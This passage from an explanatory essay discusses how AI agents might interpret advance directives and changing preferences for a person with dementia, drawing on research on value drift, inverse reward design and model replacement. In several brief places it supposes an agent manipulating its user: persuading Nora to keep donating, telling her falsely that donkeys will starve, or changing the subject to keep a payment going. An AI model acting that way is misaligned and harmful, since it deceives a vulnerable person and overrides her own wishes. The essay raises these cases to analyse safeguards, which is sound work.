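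The plain sum isn't among the eight. It works only if a point is worth the same to the author and the present person, which nothing guarantees. If the present Nora's points were worth twice as much, the sums would be tied at 14. She could also win by reporting 13 instead of 7, and the author could have prevented that by writing 20 instead of 10. Carroll and colleagues describe the same kind of contest between a person's different states of mind and note that it has no end.

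### The same numbers, the opposite verdict

Carroll and colleagues argue that preference scores alone may not contain enough information for a formula to block only the bad kinds of influence. In one of their examples, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. He initially scores seeing them at −100 and being left alone at 10, but once he believes them, he scores seeing more at 100 and being left alone at −100. Over three steps, the real-time objective, which scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step, totals 100 if the system converts him and 30 if it leaves him alone.

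In another example, Diana is tired and scrolling on her couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want to be nudged, but she is in favor of it once she has some energy. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, but no formula that uses only their scores can do both, because the scores are identical.

Nora's move from 2 to 9 is just as hard to judge from the numbers. The agent could cause it by showing her old photographs from the sanctuary or by falsely telling her that the donkeys will starve.

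### How much a chatbot can shift

Chatbots affect what people value. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short conversations with chatbots were meant to make participants judge certain acts more strictly or more leniently. Their judgments shifted in the intended direction, and the shift was still there 14 days later. No experiment has tested whether software can move someone like Nora by seven points.

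In *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026), a chatbot shifted people's priorities toward a more personal focus without trying to persuade them. It named no values and acted only as a partner to think with. The shift was about as large as in experiments designed to alter values, but it had faded by the next task. It may have been so brief because the chatbot wasn't trying to persuade anyone, but the two experiments differ in other ways too.

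If Nora settles an instruction at the end of a chat with her agent, she may therefore be recording the chat's effect on her. Asking her again the next day would reveal a shift that fades quickly, but if the effect of deliberate persuasion lasts two weeks, waiting one week would not be enough.

Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, expects AI advisers to have the most influence on people who consult them constantly, are easily impressed or have few people to talk to. Lang compares the heaviest users to Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease in a well-known thought experiment, who relies on his notebook as others rely on memory. Nora may come to depend on her agent in the same way, but unlike Otto, she would be relying on something she didn't write herself.

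### Telling a change of mind from noise

Even if nobody has influenced Nora, she may give a different answer without having changed her view. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) measured how often people contradict themselves on a moral question over up to two weeks. Participants chose which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney after reading eight facts about each, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes.

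The researchers planned five sessions of 60 choices each. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, in shuffled order so that people wouldn't recognize them. Of the 1,410 participants, the analysis covers 404 who passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to a repeated pair between 6 and 20 percent of the time. They changed their answers less often when seven of the eight facts favored the same patient than when the facts were evenly split.

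Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's answers in each session, to see which facts the person seemed to rely on. They then split people at the median twice, once by how steady their answers were and once by how steady their models were. 147 people were in the steadier half both times, and 153 were in the less steady half both times. Another 49 were in the steadier half only for their answers, and 55 only for their models.

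The study calls a change legitimate if it comes from something like reflection or a new value, and arbitrary if it comes from something like tiredness or wandering attention. But its data aren't enough to tell which kind a change is. People with steady answers tended to rely on fewer facts as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case an AI system should follow their later answers, or they may have been tired and taken shortcuts, which would make their earlier answers the better guide. People with unsteady answers kept weighing many facts, either because they had not yet formed a view or because they took each case on its merits. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons, since choices alone rarely reveal them.

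The rate at which people contradict themselves on repeated pairs within one session gives a rough measure of noise, because they have had very little time to acquire new values. The study's main stability score combines these contradictions with those between sessions. Nora's agent could measure the two separately by sometimes asking her about the donation twice in an afternoon. If those two answers differ as much as her answers in March and April do, the difference between the months is little evidence that her values changed.

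Unsteady people are also harder to predict. Models each trained on one person's choices had an error rate about 16 percentage points higher for people who were unsteady on both measures than for people who were steady on both. For the unsteady group, errors mostly grew with time since training. The participants were healthy people deciding about strangers' kidneys, but patients' wishes about their own treatment also change often.

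### The Anchoring Problem

An AI adviser has to respond when a user disowns an old value, even if it can't tell why the user changed. Lang calls this the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and keep to the values the user started with, or "chase the horizon" and adopt whatever values the user now says they hold.

Lang imagines an adviser with separate models of the user as they are and the person they want to become. The user is a lapsed vegetarian who had hoped to return to the diet, and they ask whether to eat a meat dish that a generous host has offered. The adviser brings up the vegetarian ideal, and the user replies that this ideal isn't theirs.

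When a user denies holding a value that the adviser attributes to them, the adviser may have misunderstood them from the start, the user may have changed, or the user may still hold the value and be denying it because living up to it is hard. "I never believed that" suggests a misunderstanding and "I no longer believe that" suggests a change, but a person making excuses could say either.

Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user discuss what has changed and both must give reasons. The adviser asks for more justification when a change is sudden, large and unexplained. It doesn't stop users from doing what they like, but it can decline to revise its models until they have justified the change. If users feel they have betrayed themselves, that suggests weakness of will, while feeling distant from the old value suggests a real change. If the evidence is unclear, the adviser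 doesn't revise its models.

Waiting for a good argument is sensible for the vegetarian, but it could fail for Nora and Daniel. Nora may really have stopped caring about donkeys and be unable to explain why, so the adviser would hold her to her old values by default. Daniel, at the start of a manic episode, can give fluent reasons for renting a warehouse, so the adviser might accept his new preference. How well someone argues is a poor guide to whether their values have really changed. Lang leaves to future work the design of advisers for people who can't manage a long discussion.

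Healthy people can't always justify their best changes in values either. Lang mentions Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing it is wrong. If an adviser had asked Huck to defend his new values, he couldn't have done it.

### How the preference changed

It may help to ask what caused a change in preferences instead of how well the person defends it. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) lists several causes: people learn facts, reflect on what they value, drift, deliberately take up new ways of life, and adapt to what is available.

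Preference changes that come from learning are the easiest to handle. If Nora wants to stop the donation because she misread $40 as $400, the agent can correct the figure and ask her again. It would then follow her informed preference, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider a partial solution. This doesn't help if she knows the figure and has stopped caring, because neither her old preference nor her new one is better informed.

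Adaptation can make a bad situation look satisfactory. If Nora moves to a care home where nobody has time to take her out, she may stop asking. An agent that looked only at her current preferences would conclude that she was content staying in.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that designers can solve the problem by adding up a person's preferences at different times. Somebody would have to choose the weights, and the method treats a person as a collection of moments, although people plan and act as one person over time. They propose instead that an AI assistant meet the standards of a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. For Nora, those standards would need a rule for this conflict. Human proxies already have two such rules, substituted judgment and best interests, but people still dispute which one to use.

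### Limits on influence

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) argue that because AI systems will inevitably shape what their users want, designers should limit how the systems do this. They propose that a system pursue its best estimate of the user's well-being within five constraints. The last column applies these constraints to the plan to persuade Nora to keep donating.

| Constraint | What it asks of the system | Effect on the plan |
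|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Limit conflict between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values | Allows it if she still sees herself as generous |
| Reflective endorsement | Act in ways she will approve of when she looks back | Allows it, since she now rates the donation at 9 |
| Bounded influence | Keep her preferences from moving too far or too fast from where they would otherwise be | Forbids it if the limit is under seven points |
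| Epistemic integrity | Avoid adding to her factual errors | Forbids false stories about starving donkeys |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Keep her options open when it is unclear what she wants | Favors holding the money back for now |

Reflective endorsement is a weak safeguard here, because Nora approves only as a result of the persuasion. Endorsement also depends on when the person looks back. Kanwal and Tran use the person's preferences at the end of the period. For Daniel, a designer could end the period a month after he recovers, when he can say whether he is glad the chatbot refused him. But Nora's final preferences will probably be the ones she has when her dementia is severe.

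Bounded influence stops the persuasion, but it could also stop an agent from slowly encouraging a withdrawn Nora to see her friends again. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that such limits are inadequate when a person's existing course is harmful. Their proposal is a mathematical sketch that does not specify the limits or the methods of measurement, and they accept that somebody must still decide which changes count as improvements.

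### Naming acceptable changes in advance

Nora could make that decision herself. Carroll and colleagues note that their model has no direct way to express a preference about how one's own preferences change, and suggest that adding one might help. A directive can do it in ordinary language:

> If I ask you to stop the donation, remind me how much it is and what it is for. If I ask in three different weeks, without you raising the subject, stop it. I don't have to give reasons. Don't try to change my mind.

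The reminder guards against mistakes of fact, and the three weeks guard against random variation and bad afternoons. The agent can't create the change by bringing the subject up, and Nora doesn't have to win an argument. In the model, the author's 10 points count until the present Nora meets the conditions, and her own 7 count after that.

But suppose in the second week she tells the agent she doesn't care about any three-week rule. If the rule also governs attempts to change it, the Nora who wrote it remains in charge and the agent keeps paying. But if the present Nora can discard the rule whenever she likes, it never bound her. Lang raises a similar difficulty about letting users choose how their adviser judges changes in their values. If a user later revised the method, the adviser would have to use the old method to approve the new one, and would give up the authority its approval rested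 on. A further rule about changing the rule would raise the same question.

Naming acceptable changes doesn't settle whose preferences count, because the clause can't establish that the author was entitled to set the terms. Something outside it, such as the law on revoking directives, has to do that. The clause can still make the dispute much smaller. Someone who thinks the present Nora should have the last word loses about three weeks and perhaps $40. The author has to say only what sort of change she would trust, not predict what she will want at 77. Many authors might choose generous terms, as nearly everyone with dementia in the Let's Talk Tech pilot did.

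The method is much less useful when the delay itself determines the outcome. Requiring a three-week wait before treating pneumonia would amount to refusing treatment. An author could also write that no change after her diagnosis counts, but this would only restate the original directive and still give no weight to what she wants now.

Conditions like these also give the agent something new to manipulate. If its maker earned a fee on each payment, the agent could change the subject whenever donkeys came up, and Nora might never reach three weeks. Someone other than the agent should therefore keep the count. Nora's daughter would inherit whatever the sanctuary doesn't get, so Nora's brother might be a better choice.

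## How to read an instruction in circumstances its author did not foresee

Even if Nora never changes her mind, her circumstances can change so that an instruction no longer fits. Her directive includes the words "no ventilator," which she wrote while picturing people who never come off the machine. At 77 she gets pneumonia that doctors could probably cure with a few days on a ventilator. She can no longer make the decision, so the doctor asks her AI agent what she wanted.

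The agent could apply her words exactly, try to serve the purpose behind them, or treat them as incomplete evidence and act cautiously. Researchers and philosophers have developed versions of all three approaches, and the doctor could get a different answer from each.

### Applying the words exactly

Devitt proposed the strict approach for autonomous weapons. Before a mission, a commander works through simulated scenarios with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation slows down events that are too fast for a human to follow and speeds up long, uneventful patrols. The commander then signs an advance control directive. The directive lists the missions and actions the system may carry out, the terrain and weather the system is fit for, the commander's goals and risk tolerance, and who is responsible for what. In the field, the system compares its sensor readings with the scenarios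 in the directive and acts as the directive prescribes. It can't depart from the authorized actions, so a particular human can answer for what it does.

Devitt admits that the analogy with health care is imperfect because commanders don't risk their own bodies by signing, though they may suffer morally if the system does harm. Devitt also warns armed forces to take seriously the evidence that living wills often fail, because battles are unpredictable too. Devitt answers that engineers can limit a machine to functions that people are able to plan for, but this doesn't help Nora, who can't limit her illnesses to the ones she planned for.

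A commander can also revise the directive before the next mission, but Nora can't revise hers once she loses capacity. She will probably die if her doctors do nothing, whereas a weapon that meets an unexpected situation can often safely do nothing. Even for weapons there may be exceptions, and Devitt asks whether an autonomous vessel should ignore a stranded ship nearby.

Strict reading also requires interpretation. Someone has to decide whether a mask that pushes air into Nora's lungs counts as a ventilator, and such judgments can be wrong. Devitt describes a sensor that reports an enemy truck with 95 percent confidence when it is pointed at cardboard wheels. Still, strict reading is the most predictable of the three, and it suits limits on the agent's own power. If Nora caps the agent's spending at $300, the agent shouldn't reason that she would have wanted to spend $400.

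### Serving the purpose

Medicine already has a way to read instructions by their purpose, called substituted judgment, which means deciding as the patient would have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the orthodox view treats even a written directive as an aid to substituted judgment, so a doctor who takes this view can ask what the patient meant "no ventilator" to prevent.

Oleg Trott's essay *Alignment* similarly proposes that the developers of a very capable AI tell a language model to do what a particular person, "having considered this carefully for a while," would have wanted it to do. The instruction refers to the person as they were before the AI became superhuman, so the AI would gain nothing by later manipulating what they want.

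Readers of the essay objected that careful thought may not lead to one answer, because a person's conclusion can depend on which arguments they hear first and what mood they are in. One reader replied that this needn't matter much, since many of the possible conclusions could still lead to a very good future. That reply is reasonable about the future of humanity, but it doesn't help Nora's doctor, who has to decide whether to connect the machine. Nora might refuse if she thought first about a friend who died on a ventilator, but accept if she thought first about her chance of going home.

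Purposive reading also gives the most power to the agent, which can set aside a clear instruction by finding a purpose that the instruction no longer serves. Participants in Sim and colleagues' workshops feared this.

### Treating the words as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops a cautious approach for robots. In its example, an engineer named Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass when she writes a reward function, the formula that scores the robot's behavior. The robot then encounters lava, which she forgot about. Her formula gives lava an arbitrary score, so a robot that follows the formula literally may drive into the lava.

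Their method treats the formula as evidence of what Alice wants. It assumes that she probably chose a formula that works well in the situations she was thinking about:

P(formula | aim, expected situations) ∝ exp(β × V)

*V* measures how well a robot following the formula would serve her true aim in those situations, and β measures how good she is at writing formulas. Bayes' rule then converts this into the probability of each possible aim, given the formula she wrote.

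Alice considered no situations with lava, so she would have written the same formula whether she wanted the robot to avoid lava or didn't care about it. The robot therefore can't rule out that lava is terrible. It plans for the worst score that any aim Alice might plausibly have had would give, so it drives around the lava.

In simulations where lava covered about 5 percent of the map, robots using this method entered it less often than robots that took the formula literally. The method also helped when the robot had no category for lava and received only 50 raw measurements for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when software first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target. Robots that took the formula literally treated lava as the target when the software classified it that way. For robots using the method, Alice's aim was harder to infer because they had to work from routes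 planned on the already sorted map.

A robot this cautious also avoids good surprises, such as a pot of gold. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that it would be essential to ask the designer follow-up questions, but Nora can no longer answer any. Their method also assumes that people write good instructions for the situations they foresee. That is doubtful for living wills, since people often misunderstand even the treatments they have thought about.

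Later researchers extended the method. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each situation, and the system infers the common aim. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes systems that ask the user about situations when the systems are uncertain. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) developed the approach further, and *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) built on its code. All this work concerns numerical reward functions, so it supports the cautious reading of a written directive only by analogy.

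### A ventilator for a curable pneumonia

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that Nora rejected any use of a ventilator, and a 0.7 probability that she rejected only permanent dependence on one. The doctor could ventilate her for as long as necessary, withhold the ventilator, or try it for five days and then reconsider. The table gives each option an invented score under each interpretation.

| Option | She rejected ventilators as such (0.3) | She rejected permanent dependence (0.7) | Expected value | Worst case |
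|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventilate | −10 | 8 | 2.6 | −10 |
| Withhold | 0 | −10 | −7 | −10 |
| Five-day trial | −4 | 8 | 4.4 | −4 |

The expected value of the trial, for example, is 0.3 × (−4) + 0.7 × 8 = 4.4. An agent that read the instruction strictly would withhold ventilation, which has the lowest expected value. An agent that served her most probable purpose might recommend ventilating. Telling the agent to be cautious wouldn't help it choose between withholding and ventilating, because the worst outcome of each is −10. The trial has the highest expected value and the least bad worst outcome, but the agent can recommend it only if somebody thinks of it.

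To estimate how probable each aim is, the agent needs evidence beyond the sentence "no ventilator", such as what Nora told her daughter. Either aim would have led her to refuse a ventilator in the situations she was picturing, so the sentence doesn't favor one over the other.

What Nora knew when she wrote the sentence also matters. Suppose a doctor had just explained that some people need a ventilator for only a few days. If she objected only to permanent dependence, she would probably have added an exception. If the chance that she would leave it out was one in five, the probability that she rejected ventilators as such rises from 0.3 to 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2), or about 0.68. The trial would still have the highest expected value, because withholding is better only when that probability exceeds about 0.82.

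The trial's advantage over open-ended ventilation depends on five days being long enough. If stopping then might kill a patient who would have recovered on day eight, the trial's value is less than 8 in the case where Nora objected only to dependence. If that value is below about 5.4, open-ended ventilation has the higher expected value.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out another weakness of the worst-case test, which is that its result depends on what counts as zero. If the agent scores each option by how much better or worse it is than withholding, the worst cases are 0 for withholding, −4 for the trial and −10 for ventilating, so withholding now ranks first. If the agent compares each option with ventilating instead, the trial and ventilating tie at 0 and withholding falls to −18. The order of the expected values is the same either way. An engineer who programs an agent to avoid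 the worst outcome may therefore decide whether Nora gets a ventilator by choosing what counts as zero.

Some people, perhaps including Wijsbek and Nys, would reject the whole calculation because they deny that a chance of recovery can outweigh a patient's refusal. But they would still have to decide whether Nora had refused this treatment.

### When another model reads the same words

The agent's interpretation can also change when the company replaces the model behind it. According to *AI Assurance* (2026), providers retire models within 12 to 18 months of general release. At that rate, at least five models would interpret a directive that has to last eight years.

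Models often disagree about whether an answer complies with written rules. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) asked three leading models whether chatbot answers complied with OpenAI's Model Spec. Any two of them agreed about 70 percent of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the three scored 0.42. The researchers used questions designed to set values against each other, so agreement would probably be higher on routine requests.

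Much of this disagreement would exist even if nobody replaced the model. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models apply written principles to pairs of chatbot answers and pick the answer each principle favored. Different models agreed 73 percent of the time, but a model agreed with itself on a repeated run only 81 percent of the time. A single answer from Nora's current agent therefore does not reliably predict even what the same agent would answer tomorrow.

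Vague wording makes disagreement more likely. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested five models on 56 rules adapted from Anthropic's principles for Claude. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations tested. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, this happened in over 85 percent. Models should disagree less often about "No ventilator", which is much more concrete, but the experiment included nothing like it.

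Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, asked four models to recommend treatment for two patients, with or without a statement of what the patient cared about, and to rate how aggressive each recommendation was from 1 to 5. Without a statement, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 2. The statements changed the ratings by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points, depending on the model. All four models acknowledged the patient's values every time. This is a small pilot with only two patients and self-rated answers, but it is a good reason not to rely on an agent's assurance that it considered Nora's wishes.

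A newer model won't necessarily interpret instructions better. Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, changed only the model used to judge search results, not its instructions. In one dataset, replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini reduced exact agreement with human judges from 56 to 36 percent under one set of instructions but raised it from 39 to 45 percent under another. Judging search results is very different from deciding about ventilators, but this is the closest test of what happens when a newer model is given the same instructions.

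Better average performance can also hide new mistakes. *What Aggregate Scores Miss* (2026) compared commercial models with their replacements and found both reliable gains and reliable losses in all nine comparisons. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) looked for a sign, such as low confidence, that would show which answers had become worse, but no single sign worked across all the tasks. So Nora's daughter can't rely on the new model to tell her which instructions it now misreads.

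### Reasons and test cases

The simplest remedy is for Nora to record her reason. If she wrote "no ventilator, because I don't want to live attached to a machine," the probability that she rejected ventilators as such might fall from 0.3 to 0.05. The trial's expected value would then rise from 4.4 to 7.4.

If Nora has several reasons, she should say which matters most. She may hate machines and also want to live to see her granddaughter's wedding, and a list of both wishes doesn't settle what to do if she gets pneumonia. Clifford and colleagues compared two ways of applying the same list of principles. One left the weighing to a model, and the other counted how many principles favored each answer. The two methods agreed only 73 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 78 percent after the researchers improved the principles, partly by rewriting some that had failed in particular cases.

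Nora could also specify how the agent should interpret her instructions. A study by He and colleagues found that models tend to read rules broadly unless told otherwise. Giving all five models the same method of interpretation generally reduced disagreement on the most contested rules, though some methods worked better for some rules than for others. Nora might ask the agent to read her spending limits strictly and her medical refusals according to their purpose.

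Nora could use test cases to check her wording before she signs. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (Dong, Thorburn and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure ambiguity by asking people whether a rule permits particular actions. If a share *x* of them say yes, disagreement about that case is 4*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when they split evenly. Nora could ask her daughter, her brother, her doctor and two AI models whether "no ventilator" permits a five-day trial. If four of the five say no, the score is 0.64, and she should rewrite the sentence. Asking a model to rate the ambiguity directly would be less reliable, because such ratings failed in a test using rules that sounded clearer or vaguer than they were, while the method based on cases worked.

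The cases and her answers should stay with the directive, so that someone can rerun them whenever the model changes. Software teams already do this. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes running a stored set of tasks on each new model, rewriting the prompts that fail, and repeating until everything passes. But nobody should rewrite Nora's words after she loses capacity. If a case fails, her daughter could keep the old model longer, take the decision away from the agent, or have an engineer adjust the agent's other instructions.

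For this check, *RADE* (2026) uses the share of cases in which the old and new models choose different outcomes, such as acting or asking a human. Two changes in 20 cases would give 0.1. Somebody should review each change, though it may not be a mistake. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as when an agent still answers the doctor but now recommends the opposite treatment. The test for Nora's directive should therefore compare recommendations and run each case several times, because models can give contradictory answers to the same case.

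Twenty cases are also too few to prove that a replacement is safe. If the new model read 14 percent of similar cases differently, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that it would read all 20 the same way as the old one. Nora can also only write cases she has thought of. In situations she did not foresee, the cases are useful mainly because they show her aims. If she accepts a ventilator for five days but refuses one for life, the agent has much better evidence of what she meant, even if she later falls ill with something neither case mentions.

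### Review dates, expiry and asking the proxy

Regular reviews let Nora notice when medicine or her circumstances have changed. A yearly review would suit her medical instructions while she has capacity, with an extra one after a new diagnosis. A change of model should trigger a separate check, because waiting for the next yearly review could leave an untested model in charge for months.

Expiry is riskier because if her directive lapses after five years and she has lost capacity by then, she can't renew it when she needs it. The effect also depends on what happens by default. If permission for a donation expires, the money stays in her account and her daughter can send it later, but if a refusal of treatment expires, the hospital may treat her. It would make sense for permissions to spend money to expire, as signed payment mandates do, and for an old medical refusal to remain in force but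 require a human to check that it still fits.

That human would normally be Nora's proxy, who can consider facts that neither Nora nor an engineer anticipated. But the agent has to notice that it should ask. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) found that models differ in how many of the valid answers to an ambiguous question they can produce, and that larger models tend to produce more. An agent that sees only one meaning in "no ventilator" won't think it needs help. Nora could list decisions that always go to her proxy, such as refusing treatment that might save her life, even if the agent is confident.

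The agent also has to contact the right person. *Large Language Models for Summarizing Advance Care Planning Information* found that the models it tested were good at extracting resuscitation status from medical notes but slightly less accurate at identifying the decision-maker. Nora's daughter's name and number should therefore go in a separate field that the agent doesn't have to interpret.

Asking the proxy improves the decision only if her answer is reliable enough to change it. In the ventilator example, if Nora's daughter knew for certain what Nora meant, asking her would raise the expected value from 4.4 to 5.6. If she were right only two times in three, about average for proxies in the medical studies, the trial would still be the best option whatever she said. She would have to be right more than 91 percent of the time for her answer to change the choice. Her judgment would matter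 more on day five, when somebody has to decide whether to continue.

If the daughter doesn't pick up at three in the morning, the agent needs a fallback. Starting the ventilator keeps the decision open, because doctors can stop it later but can't undo a death. Most people would probably choose that fallback. But someone who dreads even one night on a ventilator might not, so Nora should choose the fallback while she still can.
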